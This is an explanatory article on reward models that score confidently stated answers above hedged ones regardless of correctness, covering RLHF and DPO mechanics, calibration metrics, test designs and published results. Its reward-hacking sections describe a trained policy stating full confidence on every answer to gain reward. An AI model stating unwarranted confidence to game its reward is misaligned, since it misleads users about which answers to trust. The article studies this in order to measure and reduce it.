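# Reward models and stated confidence: the preference for high-confidence answers, right or wrong

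## Preference pairs, reward models and stated confidence

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train a large language model to give higher-scoring answers. The score can also depend on things other than quality. Many reward models score an answer higher when it states high confidence than when it states low confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. This tendency is called the high-confidence bias.

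In one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. Suppose a language model answers 180 metres, the distance for a single session, and then rates its certainty from 0 to 10. One copy of the answer ends "Confidence: 10" and another ends "Confidence: 2". Both are equally wrong, and the second should score higher because its low rating signals that the answer may be wrong, but a reward model with a high-confidence bias scores the first higher.

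In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared high-confidence and low-confidence copies of responses that raters had marked as the worse of two. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,598 cases and the low-confidence copy higher in 374. The responses marked worse were not all false. One is a serviceable paragraph on how to detail a car.

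In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues say that an ideal reward model prefers the higher declaration of confidence if and only if the answer is correct. All five reward models in their study preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer preceded by an expression of doubt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises the earlier work as showing that reward models can also score a hedged correct answer below a confident incorrect one.

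### How a reward model learns its scores

RLHF usually has three steps. Developers first train a text-prediction model on example answers so that it follows instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. For each pair, a human annotator, or a language model prompted to do the same job, compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Finally, the developers train the SFT model against the reward model, commonly with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely.

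A penalty limits how far the policy can move in that last step. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where R is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, usually the SFT model. The number β sets the price of drifting away from the reference. Without the penalty, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

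The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. Its builders replace the output layer, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), with a layer that produces a single number. The standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out, uses the number at the last token of the response as the score and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. A confidence line at the end of an answer therefore comes immediately before the score is taken. Its position alone does not show how much it affects the score, since the network's state at the last token depends on the whole text.

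Training fits the scores to the pairs with a simple loss. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r to the same prompt,

loss = −log σ( R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.5, σ would be about 0.18, and the loss would be about 1.70. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. The push to widen the gap is proportional to 1 − σ, which is about 0.18 when the reward model ranks this pair correctly and 0.82 when it ranks the pair backwards.

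The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which σ of the gap is the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives each item a hidden strength e^R, and items with greater strength win more often. If seven out of ten raters prefer the first response, the loss is lowest when σ of the gap is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on generative models, describes the training as adjusting predicted win rates until they match those in the human data.

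This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1.5. Zhao proves that any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the difference, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary for every prompt. Scores of 3 on one question and 2 on another therefore don't show which answer is better. To find out how a reward model treats a confidence statement, a tester has to compare two responses to the same prompt, ideally two that give the same answer.

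The formula also has no term for truth. The label records which response the annotator preferred, so a reward model can learn about correctness only to the extent that those choices reflect it.

### Three meanings of confidence

The research literature uses "confidence" for three different quantities, and two of them have nothing to do with what an answer claims about itself.

Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is the certainty that a response expresses in its own text. It may be a number, as in the 0-to-10 scale of Leng and colleagues, a single word, or a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". Fein and colleagues used "low", "medium" and "high" in one of their tests because some reward models favoured particular points on a numerical scale.

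Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to the words it writes. If the model gives "180" a probability of 0.4, its confidence in that answer is 0.4 in this sense, even if it states a different number. Earlier studies reported that RLHF makes the model's probability distributions sharper. Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence partly because developers of proprietary models may not release token probabilities, and users may not know how to read them.

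The score margin comes from a different network, the reward model. When it scores one response 1.5 points above another, it predicts a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response.

A single answer can involve all three quantities. The policy might write "180 metres. Confidence: 10" while assigning "180" a probability of only 0.4, and the reward model might score that text 1.5 points above the same answer ending in "Confidence: 2". The high-confidence bias concerns the stated confidence, here the "10", and the margin between the two reward scores is used to detect it.

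### Calibration, ECE and AUC on ten answers

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The table below compares two models that give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong. Model A's stated confidence varies, while Model B's is always 100%.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A states | Model B states |
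|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | no | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | yes | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | yes | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 100% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Lower is better. Model A has three bins. At 90% confidence it is right three times out of four, a gap of 0.15. At 50% it is right two times out of four, so there is no gap. At 20% it is right once out of two, so it is underconfident by 0.30. Its ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12.

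AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In Model A's column, the right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5, so the AUC is (11 + 4)/24, or 0.625. An AUC of 1 would mean that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

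Model B's ten answers all fall into one bin with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. Every pair is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5. Any model that always states a confidence of 1 has an ECE of one minus its accuracy and an AUC of 0.5.

Real models show this pattern. Leng and colleagues used PPO with an ordinary reward model to train Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on prompts that asked for a confidence score. On GSM8K, where the model had to answer without showing any working, its accuracy was 0.1046, its ECE 0.8954 and its AUC 0.5. The accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as they would for a model that claimed full confidence on every question.

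On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the same model had an accuracy of 0.904, an ECE of 0.0958 and an AUC of 0.5047. Its ECE is nine times lower there because the questions are easier for it. Its confidence still hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as the AUC shows. ECE figures for an overconfident model are comparable only on the same questions, and even then ECE may fall because the model's answers improved while its stated confidence stayed the same.

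Neither ECE nor AUC is enough alone. If a model gave 60% confidence for all ten answers in the table, its ECE would be zero and its AUC would be 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence would be useless for telling which answers to trust. If Model A's stated confidences were all halved, its AUC would stay at 0.625 because their order would not change, but its ECE would rise from 0.12 to 0.30.

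### Reward hacking, and DPO models as reward models

Reward hacking is gaining reward through a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task better. Fein and colleagues use a definition in which a policy optimises an imperfect proxy for the true reward and ends up scoring poorly on the true reward. Zhao lists confident but false answers as one form of reward hacking in language models, along with long-winded answers that the reward model happens to score highly.

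A tester can measure a reward model's bias toward high-confidence answers without training a policy, but reward hacking requires a policy that learns to exploit the model's scores. Stated confidence is easy to exploit, since changing "2" to "10" at the end of an answer is much simpler than getting the answer right.

Some developers train without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, using the pairwise loss from above with R replaced by

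r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

This quantity plays the same role in DPO as the reward model's score does in RLHF, so researchers call a DPO model an implicit reward model. Anyone with the trained model and its reference model can compute it for any response, and so can run the same tests on a DPO model as on a reward model.

The formula follows from the penalised objective in the third step of RLHF. The policy that maximises it gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x) · e^(R/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for R gives the expression above plus β log Z(x). That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

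An implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability relative to the reference model, so it can favour the less likely of two answers. Suppose the reference model gives the "Confidence: 10" copy of an answer a probability of one in a million and the "Confidence: 2" copy eight in a million, and DPO raises the first to four in a million and leaves the second alone. The low-confidence copy is still twice as likely, but the implicit reward favours the high-confidence copy, by β log 4 to zero. Leng and colleagues included a model of this type, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, in their comparisons alongside ArmoRM.

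## How to test a reward model on answer quality and confidence together

To detect a high-confidence bias, a tester has to change the quality of an answer and its stated confidence separately. A two-by-two design does this. The tester takes one preference pair, attaches a high and a low statement of confidence to each response, and has the reward model score all four texts. For James and his sprints, the texts might be:

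| | High stated confidence | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | "540 metres. Confidence: 9" | "540 metres. Confidence: 2" |
| Rejected response | "180 metres. Confidence: 9" | "180 metres. Confidence: 2" |

Changing the answer and the stated confidence together shows little about which one affected the score. If a reward model scored "540 metres. Confidence: 9" above "180 metres. Confidence: 2", it might have been responding to the correct answer or to the higher confidence number. Pairing each answer with each confidence number gives four texts and six comparisons. Two comparisons change only the confidence, two change only the answer, and two change both.

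### The order an ideal reward model would give

An ideal reward model would give its highest score to the chosen response stated with high confidence, followed by the chosen response with low confidence, the rejected response with low confidence, and the rejected response with high confidence. A fixed bonus or penalty for confidence can't produce this order, because high confidence has to raise the score of the chosen response and lower the score of the rejected one.

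The middle of the order depends on how much a right answer is worth. A common way to grade a forecast is 1 − (s − c)², where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 on a right answer and 0.19 on a wrong one. A confidence of 0.2 scores 0.36 on a right answer and 0.96 on a wrong one. On this grade alone, a wrong answer with low confidence beats a right answer with low confidence. The ideal order, which puts the right answer higher, returns only if being right earns a bonus of more than 0.60. A reward model therefore has to value correct answers as well as confidence that fits the answer.

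For hedges, Fein and colleagues write the same order in symbols. Let C be a correct answer stated plainly, I an incorrect one stated plainly, and U the hedge. For a reward r, an unbiased reward model should satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

One test compares two versions of the same answer to the same question. The plain version reads "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

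Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer q points above an incorrect one and gives every plain answer a bonus b over its hedged copy. If a hedged wrong answer (I+U) scores 0, a plain wrong answer (I) scores b, a hedged correct answer (C+U) scores q, and a plain correct answer (C) scores q + b. Then C > C+U and C+U > I+U hold, but I+U > I fails for any positive b. Once b exceeds q, the plain wrong answer also outscores the hedged correct one. Fein and colleagues compare I+U with I and C+U with I. The first comparison detects a bonus of any size, and the second shows whether the bonus outweighs the difference between right and wrong.

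Because the inequalities allow ties, a reward model can pass the test either by treating hedges correctly or by ignoring them completely.

Fein and colleagues limit the ordering to a reward model "with capability on a task". The quadratic grade shows why. If a reward model can give "540 metres" only a 30% chance of being right, the expected grade is 0.43 for a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.78 for a stated confidence of 0.2. The model should then prefer the low-confidence copy, even though 540 is correct. With these two confidence levels, the preference should switch at a 55% chance. Fein and colleagues therefore split their questions by whether the reward model ranks the answers correctly when neither has a hedge. On questions the reward model gets right, it should prefer the plain correct answer under the ordering. On questions it gets wrong, they count a preference for the hedged version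 as a good sign.

### The four modes on RewardBench

Leng and colleagues ran their test on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The prompts cover safety, reasoning and chat. Most of the responses contain no statements of confidence, so they had to add them.

They first put a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, in front of each question. It asked for the best response, then a rating from 0 to 10 of confidence in its "accuracy or helpfulness", on a line containing the word "Confidence:". For reward models that do not accept a system prompt, they put the instruction in the user's message. The instruction was meant to help the reward model interpret the scale.

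They then added the confidence line to the end of the existing response. A high score is a random whole number from 7 to 10, and a low score is one from 0 to 3. The scores are unrelated to how the response was written or how certain the model was when it wrote it. The gap between a high and a low score ranges from 4 (7 against 3) to 10 and averages 7.

The test has four modes, and in each of them the reward model compares two texts per prompt.

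| Mode | The two texts | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| ANSWER_ONLY | chosen and rejected response, with no system prompt and no confidence line | chosen |
| CONFIDENCE_REVERSED | chosen response with a low score, rejected response with a high score | chosen |
| CHOSEN_WITH_CONF | the chosen response with a high score, the same response with a low score | high score |
| REJECTED_WITH_CONF | the rejected response with a high score, the same response with a low score | low score |

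The result in each mode is a preference ratio, which compares the number of prompts on which the reward model scored one side higher with the number on which it scored the other higher.

The two same-answer modes both compare a high-confidence copy of a response with a low-confidence copy, but the same result means opposite things in each. In CHOSEN_WITH_CONF, a reward model should prefer the high-confidence copy, since the response is the good one and the confidence is justified. A ratio of 2,985 to 0 in favor of high confidence would therefore be a perfect result. The same ratio would be the worst possible result in REJECTED_WITH_CONF, where the model should prefer the low-confidence copy of the rejected response.

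Identifying a bias requires results from both modes. A reward model that prefers high confidence on 95% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones is using the confidence line well. At 95% and 90%, it is mostly responding to the line itself, although the five-point difference shows that answer quality has a small influence. At 10% and 10%, it has a bias against confidence. The CHOSEN_WITH_CONF figure is the same in the first two cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

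### Ten pairs worked through

An example with invented scores shows how these ratios relate to the size of a bias. In ten preference pairs, the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one by 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. Adding a line that states high confidence raises any response's score by 0.45, and adding one that states low confidence leaves the score unchanged.

In ANSWER_ONLY, the chosen response scores higher in all 10 comparisons. In CONFIDENCE_REVERSED, the rejected response gains 0.45, so the chosen response wins only if its lead was larger than that.

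| Quality gap | Chosen lead in reversed mode | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.35 | rejected |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | rejected |
| 0.3 | −0.15 | rejected |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | rejected |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | chosen |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | chosen |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | chosen |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | chosen |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | chosen |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | chosen |

The ratio falls from 10:0 to 6:4. Both same-answer modes read 10:0 for high confidence, since the two texts differ only by the 0.45.

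The result in the reversed mode depends on the size of the bonus. A bonus of 0.05 is smaller than every gap, so the result stays at 10:0. It changes to 8:2 at 0.25 and 3:7 at 0.75, and at 1.05 the rejected response wins every time. Both same-answer modes give 10:0 at all of these bonuses. They show the direction of the bonus and how consistently the reward model applies it, but not its size.

The ratio in the reversed mode depends on the size of the bonus relative to the quality gaps. If all ten gaps doubled, to a range of 0.2 to 2.0, the same bonus of 0.45 would overturn two pairs instead of four, and the ratio would be 8:2. A ratio of 5:5 means that the bonus is about equal to the median gap.

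The test result depends partly on the choice of benchmark. Leng and colleagues point out that chosen and rejected responses in typical preference data differ clearly in length, tone and correctness. Clear differences tend to produce large gaps in reward, which a bonus for stated confidence is less likely to reverse. On pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as two worked solutions that differ only by one arithmetic error, the same reward model would probably change its preference more often.

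Real reward models also misrank some pairs even without confidence lines. If an eleventh pair had a gap of −0.2, the score would be 10:1 in ANSWER_ONLY and 6:5 in the reversed mode, but only four of the five losses in the reversed mode would come from the confidence lines. It is therefore better to compare the two modes pair by pair and count the switches than to subtract the totals. A fall of four could come from four pairs switching from win to loss or, in a larger set, from ten switching that way and six switching back. The second pattern would suggest that a steady bonus for confidence was not the only cause.

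### What a preference ratio hides

A ratio counts a lead of 0.001 and a lead of 5 as one win each. That is reasonable for choosing between two finished answers, but training uses the scores themselves. In the policy that maximises the penalised objective of RLHF, a bonus b for high confidence multiplies the odds of the high-confidence copy of an answer over the low-confidence copy by e^(b/β). With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.05 raises the odds about 1.6 times and a bonus of 0.45 raises them about 90 times, yet reward models with either bonus would score 10:0 in REJECTED_WITH_CONF.

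Reporting the average lead would help, but reward models score on different scales. On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between chosen and rejected responses of 2.81 points for one reward model and 20.22 for another. A confidence bonus of half a point is about a sixth of the average gap for the first model and a fortieth for the second. Dividing the bonus by each reward model's average gap makes the two comparable.

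A ratio also leaves out ties. For ArmoRM, the counts in REJECTED_WITH_CONF add up to 2,972, so 13 of the 2,985 prompts are missing. Five of the eight ratios that Leng and colleagues give for ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B are missing between 8 and 33 prompts. Ties are a likely cause, since a reward model running in low-precision arithmetic can give two texts the same score. The shortfall is at most about 1% and does not affect the conclusions here. It could matter for a reward model that hardly reacts to confidence, because a large number of ties would then be the main finding.

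Sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. At the usual 95% level, six wins out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. With 2,985 prompts and a nearly even split, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. The test sets of Fein and colleagues range from 738 questions in PlausibleQA, where the wrong options are chosen to look plausible, to 13,542 in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Near an even split, the margins for these two are about 3.6 and 0.8 points. All these margins reflect only the choice of prompts. Leng and colleagues also drew the confidence scores at random, and a second draw would change some of the results.

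The most serious problem is that a rejected response is not necessarily wrong. An annotator may have rejected it because it was dull, badly organised or less complete than the other one, and high confidence in such a response can be justified. In a safety pair, the rejected response may be an accurate answer to a request that the model should have refused. If 30 out of 100 rejected responses were right, a reward model that judged all 100 perfectly would prefer high confidence on those 30, and REJECTED_WITH_CONF would be 30:70 instead of 0:100.

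A rejected response may still be a good answer. When Leng and colleagues prepared data for retraining a reward model, they removed pairs with close scores from one mathematics dataset because the two responses often reached the same answer by different routes. Training on those pairs would have misled the reward model by teaching it that the rejected response deserved low confidence. The RewardBench test covers essentially all 2,985 pairs, without such a filter, so some of the preference for confident rejected responses may be harmless. For all of ArmoRM's preference to be harmless, though, nearly nine in ten rejected responses would have to be good answers.

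### The controls a full test needs

The four modes use three of the six comparisons that the two-by-two design allows. One of the missing comparisons sets the chosen response with high confidence against the rejected response with low confidence. The chosen response would win all ten pairs, with leads from 0.55 to 1.45, but the comparison is useful when a reward model misranks some plain pairs. A pair with a gap of −0.2 would switch to the chosen response after a bonus of 0.45, and the reward model would appear more accurate only because the tester placed the high-confidence line on the right answer. Comparing this mode with the reversed one gives the range over which the placement of confidence alone can move a reward model's measured accuracy.

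The other two missing comparisons give both responses the same confidence, high in one comparison and low in the other. They are needed because CONFIDENCE_REVERSED adds three things to ANSWER_ONLY: a system prompt, a confidence line on each response, and a disagreement between the two lines. Putting "Confidence: 9" on both responses removes only the disagreement. Suppose the ten pairs split 8:2 in this condition. The unfamiliar format could then explain two of the four losses in the reversed mode, and only the other two would clearly require the difference in confidence as an explanation.

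A neutral suffix tests whether the reward model reacts to certainty or to the look of the line. For example, a tester could end the two copies with "Reference number: 9" and "Reference number: 2". If the reward model still scores the 9 higher, it favors larger digits, and confidence has little to do with it. A copy with no number is needed to tell whether a lead of 0.45 for high over low confidence comes from a gain for the high-confidence copy or a loss for the low-confidence copy. All copies must have the same prompt, since a reward model's zero point can shift when the prompt changes.

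Fein and colleagues also used hedges that add several words to the answer, and they found that several recent reward models penalise long answers. Comparing each hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would separate the effect of doubt from the effect of the extra words.

A full sweep would attach every confidence value from 0 to 10 to each response. Leng and colleagues never used 4, 5 or 6, and they pooled the other values into two groups, so their ratios cannot show whether the reward rises steadily with the number, jumps at some point, or peaks at 10. This matters for training because a policy will move toward whichever value earns the most reward, even if that is 8 rather than 10. A sweep over both responses of all 2,985 pairs requires 65,670 scores. This takes little compute by the standards of this research, because the reward model reads each text once and generates nothing.

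The sweep should run with and without the system prompt, because a reward model may score "Confidence: 9" differently when the user has asked for a rating than when they haven't. Leng and colleagues repeated the test with the confidence lines but without the instruction, and found a weaker version of the same preference.

Finally, the answers need verified labels. Fein and colleagues take their questions from benchmarks with known correct options, but the answers are short, unlike the long responses a reward model scores during training. Their separate test for length bias suggests a way to get longer ones. They had a language model solve each GSM8K problem 100 times, checked the answers, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The average lengths were similar, at 171 words for correct solutions and 184 for incorrect ones. Adding high and low confidence lines to pairs like these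 would give a two-by-two test of correctness and confidence on full-length answers.

### The Spearman measure of Fein and colleagues

Fein and colleagues also use a measure that gives one number per reward model instead of a set of ratios. For each question, the reward model scores every answer option, and the testers record whether the correct option got the highest score. They then attach "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" and "confidence: high" to the correct answer in turn, and record which version scores highest.

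The result is the Spearman correlation between the preferred label and correctness. It compares the order of two lists of values and ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). A higher value is supposed to mean a better calibrated reward model.

The paper calls the second list "model correctness" in its description of the procedure and "answer correctness" in the caption of the results table. As described, the procedure attaches labels only to correct answers, so answer correctness would be the same for every question and its correlation with the other list would be undefined. The procedure as described therefore makes sense only if correctness means that the reward model ranked the correct option first. If the computation also attached labels to incorrect answers, the caption would be right and the description of the procedure incomplete. The published code could show which is the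 case.

Under the reading that fits the procedure, the measure tests whether the reward model prefers high confidence more often on the questions it can answer. Suppose that it ranks the correct option first on six questions out of ten, and that it prefers "high" to "low" on five of those six and on two of the other four. The correlation between ranking the correct option first and preferring "high" is then 0.36, about as high as the best unmodified reward model in the study reached.

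The correlation doesn't measure how strongly the reward model favors confidence overall. If the model had preferred "medium" on every question where it preferred "low", the order would be the same and the correlation would still be 0.36. If it had preferred "high" on all ten questions, the most extreme high-confidence bias possible, the first list would not vary and the correlation would be undefined.

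The measure also conflicts with the ideal that the paper sets out beside it, under which a reward model prefers higher confidence if and only if the answer is correct. Every labelled answer in this procedure is correct, so a reward model that met the ideal would prefer "high" on all of them and would again have no correlation. To score well, a reward model has to prefer "low" for correct answers that it fails to recognise. This is sensible behaviour for a reward model that is unsure, but it differs from the ideal, and the measure does not test how the model treats wrong answers with high confidence.

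The tester could attach each of the three confidence labels to both correct and incorrect answers, then correlate the label the reward model prefers with whether the answer is correct. A reward model that chose "high" for every correct answer and "low" for every incorrect one would score 1, and one that chose labels without regard to correctness would score about 0. The correlation is undefined for a reward model that always chooses "high", so the tester would also have to report how often the reward model chose each label.

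## What the tests found in reward models

### ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO-7B on RewardBench

Leng and colleagues ran the four modes on two models that anyone could download in 2024. ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model, scores several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and combines them into one score. For Tulu-2-DPO-7B, they used the implicit reward. For each model, the table shows the number of prompts on which each side scored higher.

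| Mode | Sides compared | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER_ONLY | chosen : rejected | 2,737 : 231 | 2,240 : 745 |
| CONFIDENCE_REVERSED | chosen, low score : rejected, high score | 1,198 : 1,754 | 1,922 : 1,063 |
| CHOSEN_WITH_CONF | high score : low score | 2,884 : 89 | 1,780 : 1,205 |
| REJECTED_WITH_CONF | high score : low score | 2,598 : 374 | 1,755 : 1,222 |

Without confidence lines, ArmoRM scored the chosen response higher on 92% of the pairs. When the chosen response ended in a low confidence number and the rejected one in a high number, that share fell to 41%. The chosen response won 1,539 fewer pairs, just over half the benchmark. If ArmoRM gives a roughly fixed bonus for a high number, the bonus is larger than the median quality gap, even though the responses in most RewardBench pairs differ clearly in quality. Part of the fall may come from the added system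 prompt and the unfamiliar format, which this test did not control for.

The same-answer modes don't have that weakness, since both texts share a prompt and a format. ArmoRM favoured the high number on 97% of chosen responses and 87% of rejected ones, where an ideal reward model would be near 100% and near 0%. Answer quality therefore changes ArmoRM's preference rate by only about ten percentage points. This task is harder than ranking a pair, because when ArmoRM scores two copies of a rejected response, it has to recognise a poor answer without a better one for comparison.

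Tulu-2-DPO-7B behaved differently, favouring the high number on 60% of chosen responses and 59% of rejected ones. With almost 3,000 prompts, the sampling error is under two points, so the preference is real, but the difference between chosen and rejected responses is too small to be meaningful. A fixed bonus of any size would have given 100% for both chosen and rejected responses, so the confidence line's effect on the score must vary from prompt to prompt. The specific numbers may be one reason, since pooling 7s and 10s would blur the preference if a 7 raised the score and a 10 lowered it.

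Even this weak preference lowered Tulu-2-DPO-7B's share of wins for the chosen response, from 75% to 64% in the reversed mode. The comparison can't show whether DPO models are generally less biased than ordinary reward models, because it includes only one of each, and the two also differ in base model and training data.

Leng and colleagues then ran the test on other reward models, all of which favoured high confidence, to different degrees. Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, the reward model they later used to train Llama3-8B, also consistently favoured the high-confidence copies of rejected responses.

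The preference for high-confidence answers was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a rating, so the instruction strengthens the preference but isn't its only cause. The instruction may make the confidence line look like a proper part of the answer. Without it, a paragraph on car care that ends in "Confidence: 2" is odd whatever the number. The result with the instruction is more relevant to training, because a policy usually states a number because the prompt asked for it, and the reward model receives that prompt too.

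### Hedged answers on four question sets

Fein and colleagues tested doubt expressed in words, and they used newer reward models. Three of the five, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which shares one training pipeline but has different base models. The number at the end of each name is the model's parameter count in billions. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time of the study. The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeBERTa, an older and weaker model that the OpenAssistant project published in 2023.

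The question sets were MMLU, PlausibleQA, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K called GSM8K-MC, and 18 multiple-choice tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated plainly. An unbiased reward model should prefer the hedged answer.

| Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer (%) | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
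|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Nineteen of the twenty figures are below 50%, and ten are below 10%. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version on about 50 of the 7,468 questions in GSM8K-MC.

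The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. With 738 questions the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so this is not chance. Fein and colleagues write that all the models significantly prefer plain wrong answers, which is true of each model overall but not of this model on this dataset. On GSM8K-MC the same model preferred the hedged version only 5.6% of the time. The two versions always give the same wrong answer, so the gap between good and bad answers can't explain the change, and the hedge's own effect on the score must depend on the kind of question.

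The other comparison sets a hedged right answer against a plain wrong one.

| Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer (%) | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4 | 30.9 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1 | 56.8 | 77.7 | 38.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5 | 46.3 | 66.8 | 43.0 |

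Fifteen of these twenty figures are below the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random, and the average is 44%. The five models did worst on GSM8K-MC, averaging 33%, and best on PlausibleQA, averaging 54%.

Fein and colleagues also report how much accuracy each model loses when the right answer is hedged. The losses are 9.4 percentage points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 23.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 27.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The mean is 22.6 points, which their text gives as "22.6%". If the four question sets count equally, average accuracy falls by a third, from about 66% to 44%. On the same assumption, DeBERTa's accuracy without hedges is only about 50%, the level of guessing, which leaves less room for a loss.

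### Hedges on questions the reward model gets wrong

Preferring the unhedged version of a correct answer is justified only where the reward model can identify the answer as correct. The next table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred the plain correct answer to its hedged copy. In each cell, the first number is for questions the model ranked correctly and the second is for the rest.

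| Plain correct answer beats hedged copy (%), ranked correctly / incorrectly | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 78.6 / 61.4 | 64.1 / 48.6 | 71.1 / 55.0 | 65.4 / 50.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 100.0 / 99.4 | 99.5 / 95.4 | 97.5 / 82.3 | 98.1 / 85.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 100.0 / 99.7 | 99.8 / 98.7 | 95.0 / 78.9 | 91.4 / 88.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.9 / 99.6 | 95.8 / 82.3 | 84.6 / 23.5 | 98.4 / 90.5 |
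| Skywork-Llama-8B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 98.6 | 98.8 / 87.2 | 93.1 / 91.4 |

On the maths questions, the four newer models preferred the plain version to the hedged one at least 99.4% of the time, whether or not they ranked the answers correctly. AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA was again the exception, preferring the plain version on 85% of the questions it ranked correctly and 24% of the others. This is close to how a reward model should treat a hedge.

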